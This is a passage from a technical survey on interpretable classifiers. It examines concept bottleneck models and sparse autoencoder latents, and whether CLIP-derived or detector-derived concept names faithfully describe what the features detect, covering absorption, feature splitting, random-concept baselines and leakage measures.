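The second part compared whole explanations. For 350 images that all the models classified correctly, workers saw the five concepts that contributed most in the label-free model and in one of three alternatives. They found the label-free explanation more reasonable than the dense backbone's in 64.2% of ratings and more reasonable than the sparse backbone's in 65.2%. When the researchers excluded everyone who had given an inconsistent answer, these figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. Workers had no clear preference between a sparse and a dense head on the same concepts, perhaps because they could not see how much of the score the five concepts covered,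 which was often 60–70% in the sparse model and a few per cent in the dense one. Neither comparison directly tests whether the explanations are true, because a list of concepts for a correctly classified image can seem reasonable even if the features respond to something else.

### CLIP as teacher and examiner

A more basic limitation of the 0.45 filter is that it compares each feature with CLIP's scores for the concept, which the feature was also trained to match. Suppose CLIP gives high "water" scores to any picture with a blue background. The "water" feature then learns to respond to blue backgrounds, and the concept passes the filter because the feature and CLIP agree on new images too. Held-out images can show whether the feature has learned to reproduce CLIP's scores, but they can't expose errors that CLIP makes consistently. Better training wouldn't make the label more accurate, because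 it would only bring the feature closer to CLIP's scores.

Some concepts that passed the filters cannot be seen in a photograph. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the label-free model's concepts, and the Places365 weights that Oikarinen and colleagues display include "good acoustics". CLIP can give such phrases high scores on pictures of concert halls because it learned from images and the texts that accompany them. The feature may then help to recognise concert halls, but "good acoustics" does not correctly describe what it detected.

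Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best where CLIP performs well. For small, annotated specialist datasets, such as medical ones, they recommend the original concept bottleneck or the post-hoc version. They also list four kinds of error that their ImageNet model makes. One is incorrect concept values, like the hat on the strainer, which they say are hard to fix in the model itself.

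### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes an image and some phrases and draws a box around each thing it finds. A language model proposes concepts for each class, as before. The detector searches each training image for the concepts listed for that image's class, and the researchers keep every box with a confidence above 0.15. A concept counts as present in the image if it has at least one of these boxes, and absent otherwise. The researchers drop any concept that the detector doesn't find in any image. The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels, partly from crops of single boxes, and an elastic net head maps the concepts to classes.

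A box requires some visible evidence, so it improves on a similarity score for the whole picture. But searching only for concepts on the class's own list creates another error. If the list for cardinals includes "red plumage" and the list for another red species doesn't, every photograph of the other species counts as an example without red plumage. The labels therefore depend on the class as well as the picture.

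Srivastava and colleagues limited the head to an average of five weights per class, a measure they call the number of effective concepts. With this limit, VLG-CBM reached 75.79% accuracy on CUB and 73.15% on ImageNet, while the label-free model reached 53.51% and 60.30%. The label-free model normally uses five to seven times as many weights, so the comparison shows how accurate each design remains when its explanations are very short. It does not measure the quality of the concepts, because the researchers also show that even a layer of random concepts can support an accurate classifier.

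The detector's labels had an average recall of 0.97 against the human attribute annotations in CUB, meaning that it found nearly all the attributes that annotators had marked. Average precision was 0.72, so roughly three in ten of its detections were of attributes that the annotators had not marked. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 reduced recall to 0.87 and barely changed precision, which was 0.71. The detector's confidence was therefore little help in separating true detections from false ones.

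These figures describe the training labels, and a feature trained on those labels may smooth out some of the detector's errors or reproduce them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that false detections have a minimal effect. As evidence, they give class accuracy and the five highest-scoring images for a selection of features, and those images do look right. They also asked crowd workers to compare explanations for 200 images. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM, the average was 3.33 against the label-free model, a modest advantage.

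VLG-CBM's explanations rely much less on absent concepts than the label-free model's. On CUB, "NOT" concepts made up 0.56% of the five largest contributions, compared with 23.1% for the label-free model, so a reader seldom has to trust that a low value means absence. But requiring a box for each concept did not remove every concept that a photograph cannot show. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes VLG-CBM explanations of bird photographs that list "distinctive song" and "similar to other vireo species". The detector must have drawn boxes for both phrases during training.

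### Other uses of CLIP's scores

Zhao and colleagues returned to CLIP for their own model, PS-CBM. They show GPT-4o a few images of each class when prompting it for concepts, so that the concepts reflect what the images contain. An image receives a concept label if the concept is on its class's list and CLIP's similarity score for the image and concept exceeds 0.20. They merge concepts with almost identical patterns of CLIP scores into one, which their classes share.

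Across 11 datasets, PS-CBM averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, VLG-CBM 75.2% with 732, and the label-free model 72.9% with 718. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP similarity again to measure whether the concepts fit the images. On one dataset, of human actions, PS-CBM scored 0.265 and the label-free model 0.199. Because CLIP had already selected and assigned the concepts, this result mainly confirms that the selection worked. On skin lesions, PS-CBM reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues had warned against relying on CLIP's concepts in this field. The concept labels also depend on the class lists, so information about the class may explain part of the gain.

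*Concepts from Representations* (2026) changes the calculation instead of the labelling model. It approximates CLIP's vector for an image as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors:

image vector = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ + remainder

A sparse coding algorithm represents each image as a weighted sum of concept vectors in which only a few weights are nonzero, and these weights serve as the concept scores. When each concept's similarity to the image is scored separately, "lake", "river" and "water" can all score high for the same picture, but in a sparse sum, once one of them has accounted for the image, the others add little. This should give cleaner labels, but the concept vectors still come from CLIP, so sparsity doesn't correct a phrase that CLIP places in the wrong direction.

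*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) computes the head's weights from text instead of fitting them. A second concept layer takes a text about the class and outputs how strongly the class involves each concept, and these values serve as the weights. A user can therefore add a class by describing it, without training a new head. Each concept's contribution then depends on two learned values, one for the image and one for the text, and the concept's label has to be right for both.

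### Stable explanations

GPT-3 gives a different list of concepts each time. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy changed only from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the explanations of the same images used partly different concepts with different weights. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat this instability as a failure of faithfulness and adjust the concept layer to reduce it.

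Their definition relies on the overlap between two lists of concept scores. If T(a) is the set of the k highest-scoring concepts in list a, the overlap is

V(a, b) = |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / k

which is 1 when both lists have the same top k concepts and 0 when they have none in common. A faithful concept layer in this sense must have a high overlap with the original label-free layer on every input, and a high overlap with itself after a small disturbance to the scores. Its class predictions must also stay close to the original model's and change little under disturbance. The researchers train the layer on a weighted sum of four losses, one for each requirement, with a smooth substitute for the overlap because counting shared concepts gives no gradient.

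To test the method, they had GPT-3 replace 5% or 10% of the words in the concept list with synonyms, and added slight noise to CLIP's text vectors or to the image pixels. They then measured the relative size of the change in the concept scores. With 10% of the words replaced, the scores for CUB changed by 23% in the ordinary label-free model and by 1.2% in the stabilised model. Across all tests, the stabilised version reduced changes in concept scores and class outputs by about 90% on average, with almost no loss of class accuracy.

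A synonym should leave the concept much as it was, so a change as large as 23% suggests that the original model's features depend on wording as well as meaning. The stability that Lai and colleagues measured is a useful property, but the stabilised model's low figure is weaker evidence that its labels are correct, because the definition compares the new explanation with the old one and never with the image. If the original model lists "a hat" among its top concepts for a picture of a strainer, a stabilised version that keeps it there meets the requirement. A "water" feature that responds reliably to blue backgrounds could also be stable, even though its label is wrong.

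### Concept bottlenecks for text

Most concept bottlenecks classify images, but Srivastava and colleagues cite several for text, including work by Ludan and colleagues (2023), Tan and colleagues (2023), and Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024). The head does the same arithmetic for text as for images. For example, a classifier of film reviews might score each review for "praises the acting" and "complains about the length", then add up the weighted scores. CLIP compares pictures with phrases, so the training labels for text have to come from people or from a model that judges text. If that model labels sarcastic praise as sincere, a feature trained on its labels will probably make the same mistake, and checking the feature against the same model's labels will not detect the error.

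## Fitting a head to sparse autoencoder features

A concept list written in advance can leave out things the backbone detects and include things it cannot, such as "loud music". Methods based on sparse autoencoders instead look for recurring patterns in the deep features first and then try to name them.

### The autoencoder and two kinds of sparsity

Let a be the vector of deep features for one input. In the version that Rao and colleagues use, the autoencoder computes

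z = ReLU(Ea)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₕdₕ

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and z holds the values of the h latents. Each latent j has a direction dⱼ, a learned vector of the same length as a. The autoencoder rebuilds a by multiplying each direction by its latent's value and adding up the results. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₕ)

The autoencoder's training loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty. This is the L1 penalty from the elastic net, applied to the latents' values on each input instead of to the weights of a head. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values on each input. Neither version needs class or concept labels. Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and then used the same latents for four classification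 tasks.

A linear head takes z as its input, so latent j contributes wⱼzⱼ to a class score. The latents' values can be sparse when the head's weights are not, and vice versa. The numbers in the table's rows for latents are invented.

| Head | Nonzero inputs on one image | Nonzero weights per class | Terms in one image's explanation | Weights to read for a whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse head on standardised deep features | 2,048 of 2,048 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
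| Dense head on latents | 40 of 8,192 | 8,192 | 40 | 8,192 |
| Sparse head on latents | 40 of 8,192 | 20 | at most 20 | 20 |

With a dense head on latents, each prediction has a fairly short explanation, but the rule for a class has too many terms to read. With a sparse head, a latent adds a term to the explanation only if it is active and has a nonzero weight for the class, so an explanation may have only three or four terms. If no latent meets both conditions, the score equals the bias.

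Zero also has a more natural meaning for latents than it had in the label-free model, where it meant "average". A latent at zero is off and contributes nothing, as long as the latents are not standardised before the head is fitted. However, a latent at zero does not reliably mean that the concept is absent, because latents are often off even when their concept is present.

### Naming a latent by its direction

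Rao and colleagues named each latent j after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the latent's direction, dⱼ. Their reason was that when only latent j is active, the autoencoder's output is a multiple of dⱼ, so dⱼ should resemble CLIP's vector for an imaginary image that contains only the latent's concept. They also put an L1 penalty on the head's weights, so both the latent activations and the weights are sparse.

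To check the names, the researchers sampled latents with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity between direction and word. Participants looked at the images that activated each latent most strongly in three datasets. They judged whether the images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the name fitted it. The latents were more consistent than the individual units of CLIP's image vector, which CLIP-Dissect had named. Latents with lower similarity were less consistent, and their names were less accurate. The displayed examples, such as an "asleep" latent that responds to sleeping animals of several species, have high similarity, so they show the method at its best.

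The head's penalty does not depend on this similarity. A latent with a poorly fitting name can receive a large weight if it helps to separate two classes, and the explanation will then show that name in the same way as a well-fitting one. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to improve the names. Their list consists of single words, so a latent for conical beaks could at best be called "beak".

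Naming a latent from its direction dⱼ also leaves a gap in the evidence. The direction determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction, but the sentence "rejected because of water" is a claim about when the latent is on, which the matrix E determines. A latent's direction could lie very close to "water" even if the latent is on for only some pictures that contain water.

### Naming a latent from images

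*Concepts from Representations* names latents from the images that activate them. Its method, PCBM-ReD, trains an autoencoder on each task's images, with four times as many latents as deep features. For each latent, it takes the 20 images with the highest values, and a multimodal model describes each image without naming its class. A language model then proposes ten short phrases for what the 20 descriptions have in common. It also rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful it is for the task, and the method discards phrases that score 6 or less.

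PCBM-ReD fits its head to concept scores, not to the latents. It selects a set of phrases whose CLIP text vectors can reconstruct the image vectors as a weighted sum, and each phrase's weight in that sum is its concept score. A phrase first written to describe a latent therefore ends up labeling a different quantity. Even if it described the latent perfectly, that would be little evidence that it describes the score the head multiplies.

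PCBM-ReD also enforces sparsity only per image, leaving the weights for each class dense. This sparsity is mild, because the method tries only values of 650 or more when choosing the number of nonzero concept scores. The three concepts shown in an explanation may contribute only a small part of the class score.

The method averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features. The table shows the percentage accuracies that *Concepts from Representations* reports for a smaller version of CLIP.

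| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, unnamed features | 88.80 | 70.10 |
| Label-free concepts | 86.40 | 65.13 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.63 | 66.48 |
| Discover-then-Name | 87.60 | 67.50 |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.61 | 70.03 |

Discover-then-Name was more accurate than the label-free model on both datasets, although its autoencoder was not trained on the CIFAR images. Starting from patterns in the backbone therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy much.

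The evidence on PCBM-ReD's names comes from 39 volunteers, who rated explanations of correctly classified images. They judged whether the concepts were visible features, described the image, and had a clear link to the class. PCBM-ReD scored higher overall than an earlier method whose concepts came from a language model that was given no images, but lower on photographs of food. Some of the published explanations are plainly wrong. For a correctly classified picture of a Tibetan terrier, the top three concepts include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "a black dog with a short snout", which can hardly both describe the same dog.

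### Testing a name on new data

HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text but adds a test. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure using news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. HypotheSAEs trains an autoencoder on text embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent whole texts, and selects the latents that best predict the number of readers. A lasso (the elastic net with α = 1) can make this selection. A language model then compares texts on which a selected latent is high with texts on which it is low, and describes how they differ. Its descriptions of latents from the headline data include "Economic inequality" and "Protests or actions of dissent".

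Each phrase becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. To test it, a researcher can have a language model mark which new headlines mention protests, then check whether those headlines attracted more readers. Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an autoencoder, such as topic models or just prompting a language model, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

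The test is stricter than looking at a latent's strongest examples because it uses the meaning of the phrase. But it tests whether the phrase predicts engagement, not whether the latent matches the phrase. A hypothesis about protests could be true even if the latent that suggested it responds to protest headlines only when they contain a question. The mismatch is harmless for someone who wants to learn about headlines, because they no longer need the latent once they have the phrase. In a classifier whose explanations name the latent, it would be a labelling error.

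### Adding chosen concepts to an autoencoder

Autoencoder latents may also miss a concept that the user cares about. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP features of ImageNet images. They used CLIP-Dissect to label each latent with the best-fitting phrase from a list, then counted the phrases used at least once. The latents covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, 72.8% of the ImageNet concepts from VLG-CBM, and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. The last figure probably understates coverage, because a word goes unused whenever a near synonym fits slightly better.

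The researchers scored each latent for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score is CLIP-Dissect's measure of how well the latent's values match CLIP's scores for the assigned phrase. To measure steerability, they fed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, set the latent to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the latent's phrase. Only 18.8% of latents were above average on both scores, and 36.3% were below average on both. When the researchers replaced the average steerability with a baseline taken from CLIP's own units, the share above both thresholds rose to 29.1%.

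Their concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE) discards the latents with the lowest sum of the two scores and keeps about 30,000. It then adds a unit for each concept on the user's list that no retained latent already covers, roughly 2,000 in the main experiment. Training leaves the retained latents fixed and gives the new units three objectives:

- They must help to restore the reconstruction quality lost in pruning.
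- Their values must match CLIP's scores for their concepts, under the same cosine cubed similarity that Oikarinen and colleagues used.
- When the rebuilt vector passes through the concept units again, their values must still match CLIP's scores, which is meant to make the units useful for steering.

The table shows the average scores for each group. The steering column uses a variant of the test that sets all other units to zero.

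| Group | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Across three models, Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Most of the increase in the table comes from pruning, since the retained latents alone score 0.238 and 0.263. Pruning raises the average by removing the lowest scorers, without improving any latent's name. The added units have the highest interpretability scores, but they were trained on CLIP's scores, and CLIP-Dissect also relies on CLIP. The researchers used a larger CLIP model for evaluation than for training, and the gains persisted with several similar models from other developers. The units are therefore less likely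 to have fitted the quirks of one model, though errors shared by all such models would remain. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on CLIP-Dissect assigning accurate concepts.

Steering gives somewhat more independent evidence about the names. Steering the unit named "trees" made LLaVA answer "trees", but the unit named "canine" produced "computer", and a retained latent named "toiletries" produced "strawberry".

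Pruning makes an explanation less complete. When the original latents were switched off one at a time, losing one that was low on both scores worsened the reconstruction about four times as much as losing one that was high on both. The latents that are hardest to name thus carry a good deal of the information in the deep features. CB-SAE has no class head, but one fitted to it could use only the information that the remaining units preserve. The loss may be small, because CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the rebuilt features was 73.78%, compared with 74.07% for the original autoencoder.

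### Splitting

The number of latents is chosen before training and affects what each one represents. A pattern that has one latent in a small autoencoder may be divided among several in a larger one, an effect called feature splitting. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of "math", which may be represented by separate latents for algebra and geometry. A class that depends on mathematics in general then needs two weights instead of one, and a head trained to be sparse may keep only the more useful latent. If that is the algebra latent, the explanation would mention only algebra even though the class depends on more than that.

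Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is less pervasive than many researchers had assumed. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. In some hierarchies, such as places within larger regions, a broad feature disappeared in larger autoencoders and then returned in still larger ones, alongside its more specific parts. Their theory predicts this because it holds that autoencoders recover the same basic features, starting with the most common, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them.

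These results suggest that many latents are stable enough to be worth naming. However, about 30% of features lack a match in at least one larger autoencoder, and a match between two latents does not show which label is right for either.

### Absorption

A general latent can stay off on inputs that contain its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this effect, which Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024.

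Suppose that a backbone represents red plumage by a vector r and everything else that is distinctive about cardinals by a vector c. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. All the cardinals in the training pictures are red, so a photograph of one gives the vector r + c. Two sets of latents can rebuild it without error:

| Direction of general latent | Direction of specific latent | Values on a cardinal | Sum of values |
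|---|---|---|---|
| r | c | 1 and 1 | 2.00 |
| r | (r + c)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty is proportional to the sum of the values, so training favours the second set. In that set, the general latent is off for cardinals but on for other red birds. The images that activate it most strongly all show red birds, and its direction is exactly the one for red plumage, so both naming methods would give it the label "red plumage". But a head that used this latent would attribute none of photograph A's score to red plumage, even though the photograph shows a red bird. The score would come from the specific latent, which does little more than detect cardinals.

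Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how often latents switch off in this kind of situation. They gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". If latents worked like a checklist, the ones active on the word "shovel" should have stayed on, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. For k adjectives, the researchers computed

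lost share = |S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

where S₀ is the set of latents active on the noun in the plain sentence, Sₖ is the set active on it after the additions, and S₀ \ Sₖ contains those that were in S₀ but not in Sₖ. Over 200 such sequences, the lost share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew with the number of adjectives.

Absorption is probably only part of the reason. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same pattern as other autoencoders. In a TopK autoencoder, some loss is unavoidable because each new latent among the K largest displaces another. Bolik and colleagues also found that the automatic descriptions of lost latents scored slightly lower for fit, so the latents that switch off may be ones whose names were already doubtful. The study covers only adjectives before nouns, but it gives a reason to distrust zeros in an explanation.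 A latent called "shovel" might contribute to one sentence and not to another that differs only in the shovel's colour.

### Different runs, different latents

Two autoencoders that differ only in the random seed used to start training learn partly different latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Many concepts vary continuously, and a language model may represent them along a curve or curved surface (a manifold). For example, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface.

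An autoencoder has to cover a curved shape with a limited number of straight directions. It can divide the colours between red and orange at one point in one run and at a different point in the next, and rebuild the vectors equally well both times. If so, no single latent is "the" latent for orange. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often cover a curved shape with overlapping narrow and broad latents. They warn that anyone who examines these latents one at a time may find no meaning in them, or a meaning that isn't there.

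With a sparse head, two training runs could yield equally accurate classifiers that explain the same photograph in different terms, and both explanations would be exact sums. A narrow name such as "orange-red" could be correct for its latent and still mislead if the head gives neighbouring shades similar weights through other latents that the reader does not see.

### Comparison with random directions and plain linear probes

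Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders whose encoders or decoders kept their random starting values. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), these performed comparably to fully trained ones at sparse probing, which means detecting a concept from a few latents, and at changing a model's behaviour by editing latents. Success at these tasks is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful units, and so is the accuracy of a sparse head on latents, since the head is a kind of probe.

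Hoang and colleagues also removed individual latents from a language model in many contexts and compared the changes in its output. Few latents had the same kind of effect each time, even among those with a clear meaning. The last step of a sparse linear head does not have this particular problem. No layers follow it, so removing latent j always lowers the class score by exactly wⱼzⱼ.

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents are better than the original features for detecting a known concept. According to the position paper by Peng and colleagues, Kantamneni's team assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the internal features of the language model Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an autoencoder for that model. The classifier on latents did not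 outperform the one on the original features, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, where cleaner inputs might have helped. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected them better than latents did.

Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder computes its latents from the original features and rebuilds those features imperfectly, so the latents may lack some information about the concept. Someone who already knows that a head needs a "water" feature, and has pictures with and without water, is probably better off training a linear classifier for water on the deep features, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for their concepts.

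### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. Detecting basketball players, or making a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, requires someone to specify the concept at the start. Autoencoders are more useful when the goal is to discover the concept, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. A researcher who has not thought of "economic inequality" cannot train a linear classifier to detect it, but could find it in an autoencoder's list of features, which is short enough to search. Peng and colleagues don't rule out progress on known concepts, and they cite some recent positive results there.

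They concede that a latent may not match its label reliably, since some headlines contain the concept but do not activate the latent. This does limited damage in discovery because a researcher can annotate the headlines for the concept directly, test the hypothesis on those annotations, and ignore the latent from then on. The same unreliability directly harms the result when the task is to detect or steer a known concept.

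A sparse head on latents involves both kinds of task. Choosing a few useful latents for each class is discovery, and it can reveal a property that nobody would have put on a concept list. Once the head is in use, every prediction depends on the latents' values, and every explanation presents the latents' names as things the model detected in that input. The safeguard Peng and colleagues describe would require replacing each selected latent with a feature trained and tested on annotations of its concept. The result would be a concept bottleneck model whose concept list came from an autoencoder.

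## Why high accuracy and few weights do not show that the names are right

Suppose a network has two deep features, a₁ and a₂, and the score 3a₁ + a₂ separates cardinals from other birds. Someone adds a concept layer that computes two new numbers:

c₁ = a₁ + a₂

c₂ = a₁ − a₂

They call the first "red plumage" and the second "conical beak" without comparing either with a picture. A head with a weight of 2 on c₁ and 1 on c₂ then gives

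2c₁ + c₂ = 2a₁ + 2a₂ + a₁ − a₂ = 3a₁ + a₂

which is the original score on every image. The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, and its explanations have only two terms. It would be just as accurate with the two names swapped, or with "loud music" in place of either. Accuracy and the number of weights depend only on the numbers in the model, so neither can reveal a wrong name.

### Random concepts

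The example works because two different mixtures of two numbers are enough to recover both. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to networks with many features, under three assumptions:

- The vector of deep features, a, always lies in a subspace with m dimensions. It can then be written as a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1.
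- The original classifier is linear until its last step, softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. It computes softmax(Wa).
- The concept layer computes c = σ(Pa). The matrix P contains K rows of random numbers from a normal distribution, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

Undoing σ gives Pa, which equals PUz. With probability 1, the columns of the matrix PU are linearly independent, so its pseudoinverse, (PU)⁺, recovers z exactly. Multiplying z by U restores the deep features, and the original classifier does the rest:

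h(c) = softmax( W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c) )

This classifier makes the same prediction as the original network on every input, although none of its K concepts means anything. If the concept layer is linear, there is no σ to undo, so h is an ordinary linear head with weights WU(PU)⁺. A backbone whose 2,048 features varied in only 100 directions would need just 100 random concepts.

Real features probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. In that case, the number of random concepts needed to roughly preserve the distances between inputs grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the number of deep features. Recovering the features may require a nonlinear classifier, however, so the exact result for linear heads holds only in the flat case.

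Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder as the backbone. They gave a concept layer random, untrained weights and fitted a linear head to its outputs with an elastic net penalty. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the deep features from the random scores, and its error fell steadily, as the argument predicts.

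They then compared these heads with post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM models, whose concepts came from an annotated image collection, ConceptNet or GPT-3. These models were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset.

The experiment shows that accuracy does not distinguish faithful concepts from meaningless ones. The trained concepts may still have been meaningful, since a layer of perfectly faithful concepts could have had the same accuracy. The researchers also did not fix the number of weights per class, so the experiment does not show whether random concepts would do as well in a very sparse head.

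### Leakage

A concept score can help predict the class by indicating whether the concept is present or by carrying other information about the class. Researchers call the second effect leakage. For example, if a "red plumage" score is slightly higher for cardinals than for equally red birds of other species, a head can use the difference to identify cardinals.

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that the scores in concept bottleneck models contained more information than the concepts themselves, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Margeloiu's group attributed this to joint training, which rewards scores for helping to predict the class, and suggested training the concept layer without the class labels.

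Mahinpei and colleagues showed that accuracy is not enough to establish that the names are right. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and set the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both were false for every remaining image, so the true concept labels could not raise accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. They first trained a small network to output a probability for each concept, with no information about odd and even. A second small network then predicted odd or even from those two probabilities and was right 69% of the time.

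This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine may get a slightly higher probability of being a four than a zero does, though both are far below the threshold. In this dataset, the probability for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The second network was not linear, so a linear head might have extracted less information from the same two scores.

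Another of their tests left out a concept. They generated data from three independent quantities, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The signs of any two quantities determine the answer if they match; otherwise, the answer depends on the third. A classifier given the true signs of two quantities had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with concepts for the same two quantities reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

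Adding an unlabelled unit to absorb the missing information did not reliably work, and neither did a training method that removes correlations between concepts. Rounding the scores to yes or no is not a complete solution either, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images.

Leakage affects how to interpret a weight. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for increased tremor. A large weight on that score does not show that tremor and the disease are strongly related in the data, because the score may be useful for other reasons.

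### Measuring leakage

Debole and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that compares a model's concept scores with the true concept values. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. The difference between the second classifier's F1 score and the first's is gapℓ, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The measure is

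LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gapℓ, 0)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score of the classifiers that use true values, which makes the maximum 1. LEAK is zero if the scores never predict the class better than the true values do. It rises if scores for concepts that should be nearly useless turn out to be useful.

A concept score can differ from its annotation without being wrong. For example, a score for "long beak" may rise with the length of the beak, which is relevant to the label but not recorded in a yes-or-no annotation. Debole and colleagues also mention evidence that leakage sometimes makes models more robust when people correct their concept scores, and they leave open whether designers should always avoid it. Across three datasets, they found that class accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated in models that learned their concepts from CLIP or an object detector.

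Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that leakage and label faithfulness are different properties. They trained post-hoc models to classify images of a single coloured, textured shape and varied the images from which the models learned the concepts. They assessed leakage with two other measures from 2025, one by Schoen and colleagues and one by Makonnen and colleagues. Higher values mean more leakage on both.

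| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept error on the task | Leakage (Schoen) | Leakage (Makonnen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the task | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.0040 |
| Several shapes, all with the concept | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.0040 |
| Several shapes, at least one with the concept | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Visually different images | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.0048 |

On Schoen's measure, the model with no concept errors leaked the most, because a score can be on the correct side of the threshold for every image while its exact value carries extra information. Makonnen's measure barely distinguished the four models. Leakage values therefore do not show whether the labels are right.

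### Limiting the number of weights

Random concepts work best when a head can combine many of them, so a possible remedy is to allow each class only a few. Srivastava and colleagues supported this remedy with a theorem. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier on d deep features, and let λ be the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. Suppose a concept layer computes k random mixtures of the features. The best linear head on those mixtures reproduces the classifier's score with an expected squared error of at most

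λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

This is because a head on k random mixtures can only use weights that lie in a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. On average, a share k/d of the squared length of w lies inside that subspace, and only the part outside it causes error. With 2,048 deep features, 512 random concepts leave the bound at 75% of its starting value, and 2,048 bring it to zero. The theorem assumes that the features vary in all d directions. If they vary in only m, the argument by Schmalwasser and colleagues applies and m random concepts are enough.

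Srivastava and colleagues concluded that models should be compared at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC(W) = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket is 1 when Wᵢⱼ is nonzero and 0 otherwise. A dense head on 500 concepts has an NEC of 500, while the head with weights of 2 and 1 on c₁ and c₂ has an NEC of 2. To reach an NEC of exactly 5, the researchers computed a path of heads with glm-saga, chose the one with an NEC closest to 5, and removed its smallest weights.

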